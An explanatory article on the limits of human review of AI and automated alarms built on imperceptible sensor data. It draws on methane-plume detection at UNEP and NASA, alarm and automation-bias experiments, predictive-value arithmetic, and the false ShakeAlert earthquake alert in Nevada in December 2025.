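# Overseeing AI decisions based on sensor data that humans cannot perceive

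## What the operator sees and what the AI sees

Many AI systems work from measurements that people cannot perceive, such as radar echoes, infrared spectra, ground vibrations, or the combined readings of thousands of instruments in a power station. The usual safeguard is a person who watches the system and can overrule it. That person seldom works with the measurements directly. They get a symbol on a screen, a coloured picture or an alarm, and have to judge from that whether the system is right.

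In 2025 the wind blew out a gas flare at the Zaggut station in Libya's Waha oil field, and methane, a colourless gas, escaped. A machine-learning model at the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) detected the plume in satellite data. UNEP sent an alert, though nobody there had seen any gas, and the oil company relit the flare on 6 June. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), who built the model, describe the case in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*.

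### From the gas to the decision

The path from the plume to the relit flare has eight steps: physical signal, sensor, data link, processing, rendering, AI output, human decision, and consequence. Radar stations and hospitals have the same steps with different hardware. Natural Resources Canada's tutorial *Fundamentals of Remote Sensing* divides remote sensing into seven similar elements, but has no separate element for AI.

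The physical signal is sunlight that passes through the plume on its way from the ground back to space. Methane absorbs some of it in the infrared, weakly from 1,650 to 1,700 nanometres and more strongly from 2,100 to 2,440. One of the sensors that UNEP relies on is EMIT, a NASA spectrometer aboard the International Space Station. Its raw data are measurements of the brightness of each 60-metre patch of ground in 285 narrow wavelength bands. These data take from twelve hours to a week or more to reach Earth and enter NASA's archive, according to *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer detector that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory runs on EMIT data.

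Processing then shrinks the 285 numbers for each patch to one. The standard tool is the matched filter, which measures how closely a patch's departure from the average resembles the mark that methane leaves on a spectrum. Up to a scale factor:

score = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the patch's spectrum, μ is the average spectrum of the scene, and t is the pattern that methane would add. The matrix Σ records how the bands normally vary together, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to variation that is common in the scene. A high score can come from extra methane, instrument noise, or a surface that absorbs at similar wavelengths, as some roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and dunes do. Because the score combines 285 numbers into one, nobody can tell from it alone which of these causes produced it.

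Rendering means turning measurements into something a person can look at, in this case a map with bright pixels where the score is high. The AI outlines each candidate plume on the map, and an analyst keeps, redraws or deletes each outline. At least two analysts must confirm a plume, and a third must agree before UNEP notifies a company and a government. These analysts are reviewers, whose job is to accept, reject or correct an AI's output. An operator, such as a radar crew member, works with the output in real time. In its first eleven months, the model processed 25,024 scenes, from which analysts verified 2,851 leaks and UNEP sent 834 notices.

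At UNEP, the AI model gets less information than the analysts do. Its input is the methane map and an ordinary colour image. The analysts have both, along with maps of known infrastructure, wind data, and earlier and later passes over the same spot, some of them by other satellites. The developers left location out of the deployed model because it might memorise where leaks had occurred before. Some of the analysts' extra material is independent evidence, meaning information about the case that does not come through the same sensor, data link or algorithm as the AI's output. Other models take in the full spectrum directly, and no single picture can give a person the same input.

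Because the gas is invisible, reviewers look for equipment that could have released it. Růžička and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that NASA's reviewers are likely to reject an apparent plume over wilderness with no equipment in view, although pipeline leaks and new construction occasionally produce plumes in such places.

### Why a person cannot simply check the input

The natural way to test a doubtful outline is to go back to the raw data, but four obstacles, often several at once, make this difficult.

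Some signals lie outside the human senses. The eye responds to wavelengths up to roughly 700 nanometres. Methane's absorption begins at more than twice that, and the radio waves a radar receives are much longer still. On its own, this is the mildest obstacle to oversight. A thermal camera, for example, shows temperature as brightness, and with practice people read such images well enough.

A sensor can also have more channels than a screen can show at once. A screen mixes three colours, so one picture of EMIT's data can show only three of the 285 bands, or three blends of them. Control rooms have a similar problem, because operators can read any one of a plant's thousands of instruments but not all of them together. Someone has to choose what to leave out, usually before knowing what situation will arise.

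An operator can also see the same image as the AI but miss the decisive pattern in it. Some models flag disease on CT scans (X-ray cross-sections of the body) in which experienced radiologists find nothing. A sharper display doesn't help if nobody knows what it should bring out. Satellite work has a milder version of this problem. The newer NASA detector went through two years of EMIT scenes and flagged 247 plumes that were missing from the analysts' labels. The analysts accepted 157 of them on a second look. They had probably missed some of these because the plumes were in cloudy regions with noisy maps or at quarries, where false signals are common. These plumes were hard to see, but people could recognise them once they knew where to look.

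Finally, the operator may have no time to check the data. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, sent phones an alert about a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened, according to the US Geological Survey's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). A warning has to arrive before the shaking does, so nobody can study the seismograms first. NASA's methane analysts, by contrast, take about 26 minutes to verify and outline a plume and about 10 to reject a false one. But they can also run short of time if there is too much data. A planned mission with more than 35 times EMIT's coverage would need at least five analysts working continuously on manual detection.

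*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, says that monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. Training and clearer screens help with noticing and interpreting, but they do very little for a reviewer who never had the information. Someone overseeing a sensor with hundreds of channels is usually in that position.

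### Judging the alarms

Measuring how often an AI is right requires ground truth, meaning a record of what was really there from a method more reliable than the system being tested. For a methane leak, a technician's inspection at the valve would provide it. UNEP's test labels are weaker because they record the agreement of analysts who worked largely from satellite images. Of the 247 extra plumes in the NASA archive, the analysts could neither confirm nor deny 53. A second sensor may also pass over too late to check the first. EMIT recorded a very large leak on 21 February 2026, but another satellite, Tanager-1, found no plume when it passed over on 27 February. The leak may have stopped in between, so if the first detection had been doubtful, the second image could not have established whether it was wrong.

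Given ground truth, sensitivity is the share of real events that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases under examination. A reviewer with an alarm on the screen mostly cares about a further quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are correct:

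PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity processes 10,000 scenes, of which 50 contain a leak (a base rate of 0.5%). It flags 45 of the 50. It also flags 1% of the other 9,950, or about 100 scenes. The PPV is 45 out of roughly 145, or 31%, so more than two in three alarms are false, even though many people would call the detector 99% accurate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes contained a leak, the same detector would have a PPV of 91%.

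Real figures can be far worse. UNEP's developers tested several methods on 200 full EMIT scenes with 311 labelled plumes. A fixed threshold on the methane map found 225 of the plumes and raised 79,273 false alarms, so fewer than three alarms in a thousand were correct. A group of five trained models found 207 and raised 1,501 false alarms, so its PPV was about 12%. Specificity has no clear value here, because nobody can say how many separate places in a scene count as "no plume". Just over half of the test scenes contained a known plume. Leaks are much rarer in satellite data as a whole, so the share of correct alarms would presumably be lower on unselected scenes.

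The NASA detector gets a much higher PPV by adding a physical test. It compares the spectrum inside each outline with that of similar ground just outside, and raises an alert only if the difference closely matches methane's known absorption. From January to March 2026 it processed 7,976 scenes and issued 46 alerts. Analysts judged 43 correct, one incorrect and two unclear, a PPV of 93%. The higher PPV comes with lower sensitivity, since the designers concentrated on large plumes instead of trying to find every one.

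### Automation bias

Reviewers do not weigh alarms by formula, and an automated aid changes how they look at the rest of the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without adequately weighing other information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong alarm or instruction, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm.

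Skitka measured omission and commission errors among 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was scripted to leave out six of the 100 events and give wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges always accurate. The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the other group.

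Blind trust is a poor explanation for this, because the students underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, also object to "complacency" as a catch-all. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) and found that such errors could coexist with open mistrust of the tool. They suggest that dismissing false prompts takes time away from searching the rest of the image. They also suggest that a doctor who would have recalled a patient over a borderline spot may wait to see whether the software marks it, then let it go when the software does not. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple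 practice did not eliminate it.

Skitka's students had dependable gauges on the same screen as the aid. The reviewer of a methane outline or a radar track often has nothing comparable, which limits how accurate any review can be. Review also tends to guard against false detections more than missed ones. UNEP's analysts verify every detection that the AI flags before a notice goes out, according to *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a statement from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). They don't review a plume that the model misses unless someone searches the scene by other means.

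### Written rules and trained models

Skitka's aid followed a script, and much of the evidence about human oversight comes from this older, rule-based kind of automation. Programmers specify the conditions under which the system acts. For example, the fixed-threshold rule in UNEP's test marks every pixel where the methane estimate exceeds 500 parts per million times metres, then removes isolated specks. Anyone can read the rule and work out beforehand what it will do with a given input.

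Nobody writes the corresponding condition for a trained model. Each of UNEP's models has about 6.7 million adjustable numbers, which a training procedure set by comparing the model's outlines with those of analysts on thousands of examples. A model's mistakes therefore depend on the examples it was trained on. The training scenes came mainly from places with methane-emitting infrastructure, and Růžička and colleagues in 2025 traced many of the false alarms to cities, roads, rivers and mountains, which were scarce in those scenes. Mistakes also depend on chance. The developers trained five models with the same design and data, changing only the random elements of training, and the models averaged 3,565 false alarms on the 200 scenes, with a standard deviation of 1,830. The written rule produces the same 79,273 every time. Averaging the outputs of the five models reduced the number of false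 alarms to 1,501.

Aviation engineers, who have long experience of certifying software, take the difference seriously. De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus write in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* that current regulations and standards do not cover the move from rule-based to data-driven systems. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has a framework called learning assurance, which adapts older methods of checking software development to systems that learn from data.

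An accident with rule-based automation is therefore only partial evidence about AI. Findings about what went wrong before or after the algorithm also apply to AI, because a broken sensor, a misleading symbol or a crew short of time does not depend on how the software produced its output. Findings about how often the system errs, on which inputs, and how to repair it carry over poorly. After a rule-based failure, an engineer can often find the faulty threshold and change it, whereas retraining a model may fix one error and introduce another. Automation bias could be worse or better with AI. A model that errs less often gives its reviewers less practice at catching errors, which would make the bias worse than in the older experiments, but errors that people find absurd might be easier to catch.

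Many working systems combine a trained model with fixed rules. In NASA's methane detector, a trained model proposes the outlines, and a fixed cut-off on the spectral match, which anyone can read, determines which of them become alerts.

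## How much a reviewer can add without independent evidence

A reviewer who knows only that an alarm has sounded in a case cannot tell whether the alarm is true or false. The reviewer can still adopt a policy, such as accepting every alarm. How well the best policy can do depends on the detector's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that are true, whether the reviewer is a novice or an expert.

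### The accuracy limit

Suppose the reviewer accepts a share q of the alarms and rejects the rest. With nothing to separate true alarms from false ones, the reviewer will on average accept the same share of both. A decision is correct when the reviewer accepts a true alarm or rejects a false one, so:

accuracy = q × PPV + (1 − q) × (1 − PPV)

If PPV is above 0.5, accuracy rises steadily with q, the share of alarms the reviewer accepts, so accepting every alarm is best. If PPV is below 0.5, rejecting every alarm is best. The best achievable accuracy on alarms is therefore the larger of PPV and 1 − PPV. Mixing the two policies lowers accuracy. At a PPV of 0.7, for example, accepting every alarm gives 70%, while accepting seven in ten at random gives 58%.

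The same reasoning applies when the system raises no alert. The relevant figure here is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases without an alert in which there was nothing to find.

NASA's methane detector has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 93%, meaning that 93% of its alerts are correct, so a reviewer without independent evidence does best by accepting every alert. UNEP's group of five models had a PPV of about 12% on the test scenes, so such a reviewer would be most accurate by rejecting every alert. The reviewer would then be right about 88% of the time but would dismiss every leak the models had found. Reviewers can learn the approximate PPV from experience, which is enough to choose the better policy but doesn't help them judge any particular alert.

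Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a general form of this limit. They define the value of a signal, v, as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using it, compared with the best single action taken without it. They use this to measure what an AI adds to a person's information. With the roles reversed, what the person's information H adds to the AI's output A is:

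v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

If H contains only the AI's output, the difference is zero. The bound holds however the reviewer reaches a decision, as *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) points out for a similar measure. Careless reasoning can only leave the reviewer further below the bound.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, model responsibility as a related quantity, the average share of an outcome that comes uniquely from the human. This may differ from the share people think they have. A reviewer who accepts every alarm makes no unique contribution, even if they are recorded as the decision-maker.

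### When mistakes have different costs

Accuracy treats a missed leak and a wasted inspection as equally bad, which they seldom are. Responding to an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − PPV) times the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it has an expected cost of PPV times the cost of a miss. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice when:

PPV > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

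If a missed leak and a wasted inspection are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, as before. If a missed leak is 20 times as costly, the threshold drops to 1 in 21, or about 5%. UNEP's alarms, at 12%, are above that threshold, so the reviewer should accept all of them. Changing the costs can reverse the best policy, but the same policy still applies to every alarm, and a line of software could carry it out.

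### What one independent clue changes

A reviewer does better than a fixed policy only by treating some alarms differently from others, and for that the reviewer needs a clue that turns up more often with true alarms than with false ones. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a clue most simply in odds, meaning the probability that the alarm is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the clue = PPV ÷ (1 − PPV) × likelihood ratio

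The likelihood ratio is how often the clue appears with true alarms, divided by how often it appears with false ones.

In the earlier example, a detector raised 145 alarms, 45 of them true. Without independent evidence, a reviewer's most accurate policy is to reject them all, which is right 69% of the time. Suppose a second satellite sees a plume in 80% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. When it sees a plume, the odds that the alarm is true rise from 0.45 (45 to 100) to 3.6, a probability of 78%. When it sees nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the probability falls to 9%. A reviewer who accepts the alarms where the second satellite sees a plume and rejects the rest judges 126 of the 145 correctly (36 true and 90 false), or 87%.

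The clue has to be strong enough to move the probability across the threshold between rejecting and accepting an alarm. If only 1% of alarms were true, the same second satellite would raise the probability to about 7%. If accepting a false alarm were as harmful as rejecting a true one, the reviewer would still reject every alarm.

The clue also has to be independent. If a mineral in the soil fooled the detector, it will probably also show up on a second map computed from the same spectrum. That map therefore looks much the same for true and false alarms, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A reviewer who mistakes it for fresh evidence becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. In the satellite example, counting the second image twice would raise the apparent probability from 78% to 97%.

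Amin and colleagues call this error "correlation neglect", and their model predicts its effects from the overlap between what the person and the AI know. With little overlap, even a person who makes the error gains from the AI's advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the double counting does more harm than the new information does good. With high overlap, advice never helps, and the decision is better left to whichever of the two is more accurate on its own. These results come from a mathematical model, but they show why an extra display of the same data can do harm.

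### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested how people respond to alarms with and without a way to check them. In the study, 256 students worked in a simulated control room. About six containers of product a minute reached a control station, where a scripted alarm showed red to signal a faulty batch and green to signal a good one. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals.

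The alarm went off for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed but varied the base rate of faulty containers between groups from 5% to 81%, so the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. A correct decision earned two points, and a miss or a false alarm lost two, so it was better to call a container faulty when the probability of a fault was above 0.5. After the students had practised with feedback, the researchers told them how often the alarm was right.

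In the group with a PPV of 0.3, 18% of containers were faulty. Out of 1,000 containers, 180 would be faulty and 144 of those would set off the alarm, along with 328 of the 820 good ones. A student who ignored all 472 alarms would be right about 328 of them (69%), while one who obeyed them all would be right about 144 (31%). Some students in this group did neither and responded to an average of 47% of alarms. If they chose which alarms to obey at random, as they more or less had to, they would be right about 51% of the time. Obeying every alarm would have been the better policy only if a miss had been more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

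In the first experiment, none of the 56 students could check whether an alarm was correct. When the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.7 or 0.9, 16 of 21 students obeyed nearly all alarms. When it was 0.5 or lower, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. This is an extreme case of the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or stop responding.

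Ignoring alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect, scored best when the positive predictive value (PPV) was below 0.5, and it left more time for the arithmetic. The students who did otherwise were less rational. Of the 35 students, 16 responded to some alarms and not others, usually to more than would be expected from the PPV, and three responded to nearly all of them. Manzey and colleagues think the 16 who responded selectively were compromising because they were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded.

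They conclude that where no check is possible and PPV is above 0.5, a human is not really needed in the loop and designers should automate the response. Where PPV is lower and a miss could be disastrous, they recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airlines already do for the cockpit collision-avoidance system TCAS. In both cases, whoever writes the rule decides how to respond to an alarm.

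In the second experiment, 80 new students could open a picture of the heat distribution in the container, which always showed whether the alarm was right. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared, and no student ignored more than 90% of them, even when nine in ten were false. The table compares the students' accuracy on alarms with the highest accuracy possible for someone who cannot check.

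| Faulty containers | PPV | Best possible without a check | Achieved with a check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 18% | 0.3 | 70% | 95% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 50% | between 87% and 95% |
| 54% | 0.7 | 70% | 82% |
| 81% | 0.9 | 90% | 87% |

When 90% of alarms were true (a PPV of 0.9), students who could check perfect evidence with a few clicks did slightly worse than if they had obeyed every alarm. They checked less and obeyed more as PPV rose, so they accepted many of the false alarms. They must also have failed to act on some true alarms, since obeying every alarm would have been wrong only 10% of the time. Perhaps they ran out of time, because a container passed unchanged if the student did nothing for five seconds.

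Students at 0.1 made the opposite mistake and checked too much. A check prevents an error in one case out of ten at a PPV of 0.1, just as it does at 0.9. A right decision was worth four points more than a wrong one, so a check gained 0.4 points on average. Judging by how many chemical orders students completed in the first experiment, eight seconds of arithmetic was worth a little over one point. Most checks by students at 0.1 therefore lost them more points than they gained. These students seem to have minded a 10% risk of missing a fault much more than a 10% risk of reworking a good container, although the penalties were the same. In a real plant that preference would often be sensible.

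The third experiment made checking harder by requiring its 60 students to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. Students in every group checked a little less often, but the pattern hardly changed, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

A heavier workload had more effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students could use the original eight-second check but also had to operate a set of coolant valves. At a PPV of 0.1 they ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7 they obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. The evidence was as good as before, but the students had less time to use it. Operators facing an alarm flood in a real plant have even less time.

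The sessions were short, with blocks of about 13 minutes, and the students responded with a mouse click, whereas shutting down a real process takes work and costs money. The largest difference from sensor oversight is that the check was always correct, while a second satellite pass or a neighbouring instrument only makes one answer more likely. Manzey and colleagues leave open how reliable the extra data must be before people behave as their students did. The accuracy limit is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on any of these conditions.

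People may also fail to look at good evidence that is available to them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe two earlier studies of a simulated life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other, although they could have checked it against the system's readings. Most of those who followed it had not looked at all the information they needed to check it. In their own work, Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked at the contradicting data but discounted it or failed to take it in.

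### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two kinds of dependence. Compliance means acting as an alarm directs when it sounds. Reliance means carrying on without intervening or checking when it is silent. In the simplest account, which the psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed in 2004, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, each without affecting the other. If that is right, the extra false alarms from a more sensitive detector worsen people's responses only when the alarm sounds.

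The plant experiments fit this account. Students who met many false alarms still trusted the green light, but misses sharply reduced their reliance on it. In the second experiment, they checked none of the green lights when the NPV (the share of green lights that were correct) was 0.98, and about 40% when it fell to 0.93. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, students checked only about 9% after the same drop.

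In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found instead that an aid's false alarms made people both slower to respond to its alarms and less willing to rely on its silence, while misses only made them less willing to rely on its silence. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for a group with a perfect aid. They also tracked the cursor worse in trials when the aid was silent, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge, even though their aid never missed a failure. A third group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. These students relied on it less, but they responded to its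 alarms as quickly as the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss and may lower trust in the system as a whole.

An experiment on cockpit traffic alerts suggests the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared two groups of 12 student pilots. One group's alerting system produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and the other's produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group responded more slowly in some conditions, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but its error on the flying task was about 11% lower. It was also much better at identifying real conflicts, a result Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. They warn against extending the result to systems with a PPV below 0.5, since the PPV in their experiment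 was about 0.7.

The designs explain part of the disagreement. In the plant experiments, the groups with the most false alarms also had the highest NPV, because both followed from the base rate. The high NPV gave participants a very good reason to rely on a green light, which could have masked any loss of reliance caused by false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe also changed false alarms and misses together. Dixon and colleagues separated the two more cleanly, but they had only about eight students per group and used false alarms in 80% of the trials without a failure.

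Perceived stakes may also matter. In a 2016 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students looked for the digit 3 in blurry images, helped by a cue that was sometimes wrong. They could look again for a small fee. When the task was described as cancer screening, students whose system was prone to false alarms often rechecked, whether or not it had raised an alarm. When it was described as tissue sorting, this group rechecked far less. Across all systems, students rechecked more often when there was no alarm than when there was one, which Wiczorek and Meyer take as a sign that people particularly dislike missing something.

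Frequent false alarms can probably make people trust an alarm's silence less, too, at least when they think a miss would be serious. An operator who distrusts the silence and can look at raw data may catch a miss, but checking leaves less time for other work. An operator who sees only the alarm may distrust its silence but has no data to check.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

A system can grade its alarms by how likely they are to be true, for example red for probable and amber for possible. Grading can raise the accuracy limit because each grade has its own PPV. Suppose 100 alarms have a PPV of 0.5, so that no blind policy does better than 50%. If the system can sort them into 50 red alarms with a PPV of 0.8 and 50 amber with a PPV of 0.2, a reviewer who obeys red and ignores amber will be right 80% of the time. Grading doesn't change the best decision if every grade's PPV falls on the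 same side of the threshold for acting on an alarm.

Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other source of information. Wickens and Colcombe also gave their pilots a three-level version and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, it made the pilots fly slightly worse. The amber alert covered the hardest cases to judge, and about half of them were real conflicts, so the colour alone gave pilots no reason to lean either way and could only prompt them to look at the traffic display.

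A grade comes from the same measurements as the alarm, so if a faulty sensor produces a strong but false signal, the system may well mark it red. Grading gives the reviewer more of what the algorithm has computed, which is useful, but it isn't independent evidence.

### Recent experiments

In the closest recent test of how much access to the source helps, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had language models rather than people look for errors in AI-written text, with and without the source material. On one benchmark they measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5. Three AI judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for the missing source.

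Kumar and colleagues also found that when a system revised its work on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without any advice gave 87%. A human reviewer without evidence can thus do harm if others act on the objections, just as random rejections lower accuracy when most alarms are true. However, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% as many errors as the whole source. A reviewer of sensor data might likewise need only a small part of it, although someone would have to know which part. Text is very different from radar echoes, and most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues had committed to in advance failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than their theory.

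If people do have evidence of their own, it helps to collect their judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, about subjects such as skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines. It compared the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one where a person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The separate arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received advice were poor at telling when to take it. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they changed their minds only 34% of the time.

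A majority vote of an AI and two people depends on the people being able to judge the case unaided. If all three judge independently, and the AI is right 90% of the time and each person 80%, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If the people are guessing, that falls to 70%, which is 20 points worse than the AI alone. In Berger and colleagues' data, readers trying to spot fake hotel reviews were close to guessing, at 51.1% correct. In some comparisons on that task, voting separately did worse than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation. Independent votes on a picture that nobody can read would presumably fail in the same way. Voting separately also did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, and came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

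Some airports send every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive, instead of having the screener judge the alarm on the screen. A trace test doesn't use the X-ray image, so it can settle alarms that the screener could only guess at. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed how 99 professional screeners judged X-ray images of cabin bags on which a simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives. Screeners missed more knives when the detector framed something harmless elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports consider sending bags with alarms straight to a second inspection, or else give screeners clear instructions.

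## Faulty sensors and data links: the false Nevada earthquake alert

Earthquake warning systems issue an alert only after several stations, often many kilometres apart, have registered shaking at nearly the same time, so that each reading can be checked against the others. In the false Nevada alert of 4 December 2025, readings from five stations near the California border seemed to agree, but three of them were false because of the same communications fault.

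### From ground motion to phone alert

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage, and S waves, which travel at about 3.5 and bring most of the strong shaking. A station near the epicentre can detect the P wave early enough for a warning to reach more distant towns before the S wave does.

The standard way to detect a P wave is to compare a short-term average of the signal with a long-term one:

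ratio = average signal size over the last second or so ÷ average over the preceding half-minute or so

A station triggers when the ratio of its short-term average reading to its long-term average passes a fixed threshold. If a site normally gives readings of about 50 units and the last second averaged 400, the ratio is 8. The lengths of the two windows and the threshold vary between systems. Dividing by the long-term average adjusts for noisy sites, but the ratio doesn't show what caused the jump. A passing train, a failing seismometer or a burst of corrupted data can raise it just as an earthquake can.

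Software then has to work out which triggers come from the same earthquake. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, uses data from about 1,400 seismic stations. Its fastest program, EPIC, declares an earthquake only if at least four stations have triggered, including at least 40% of those nearby, according to ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms. EPIC estimates the location from the waves' arrival times. It estimates a magnitude from how far the ground has moved at each station, using between half a second and about four seconds of data, and then averages these estimates.

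The average gives more weight to stations with more data. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* that this weighting helps the estimate grow quickly in a large earthquake, but also makes it more sensitive to any station with an unusually large reading. One or two of the first four stations can dominate the magnitude estimate, even though several must trigger before EPIC declares an earthquake.

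A second program, FinDer, compares the pattern of strong shaking across neighbouring stations with stored templates, and the system combines its estimate with EPIC's. Another program predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each area on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. Intensity describes the shaking at one place, while magnitude describes the whole earthquake. The US government's emergency alerts go to phones in areas where the predicted intensity is at least 4, if the magnitude is at least 5.0. The MyShake app has lower thresholds, intensity 3 and magnitude 4.5, so its alerts reach people much farther away.

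In areas with many stations, the first alert usually goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins. Delivery to many phones takes another half-second to 5 seconds, and people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. For the false Nevada earthquake, the software predicted that S waves would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the first message, Reno after 12 and South Lake Tahoe after 15. If the earthquake had been real, a person who took 20 seconds to check the alert would have been too late to warn any of the three cities.

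Seismologists on duty correct ShakeAlert's mistakes, but only after the alert has gone out. The system's earlier record gave little reason to hold alerts back. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that 94 of the 95 events the system estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes. With a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 99%, a reviewer without independent evidence could do no better than approve every alert.

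### Where trained models come in

Seismologists now widely use trained models, such as the 2018 neural network PhaseNet, to pick out wave arrivals, especially when compiling earthquake catalogues after the event. For live warnings, the obvious use is to filter out false triggers. *Real-time signal/noise discrimination* (Meier, 2019) reports a deep-learning classifier that told earthquake signals from nuisance signals with 99.5% accuracy. If 1,400 stations each had ten nuisance triggers a day and the classifier let through 0.5% of them, 70 false triggers a day would remain, which is one reason to keep requiring detections from several stations before issuing an alert.

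*Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of EPIC that includes this classifier and has run on live data since April 2023. Running on live data does not mean sending public alerts, however, and ShakeAlert's description of its public algorithms includes no trained classifier. The December alert was most likely a failure of rule-based automation, although the AI Incident Database lists it.

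### The alert of 4 December 2025

The first message went out at 8:07 a.m. local time and placed the earthquake about 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada. The automatic summary that ShakeAlert (2025) generated five minutes later lists the initial, peak and final magnitudes as 5.9. Phones buzzed as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles from the supposed epicentre.

In its preliminary analysis of January 2026, USGS traced the alert to five seismometers. Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth station had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in an urban area, had triggered on local noise, which is common at such sites but seldom strong enough to matter. USGS concluded that the safeguards in ShakeAlert's software against such signals were insufficient.

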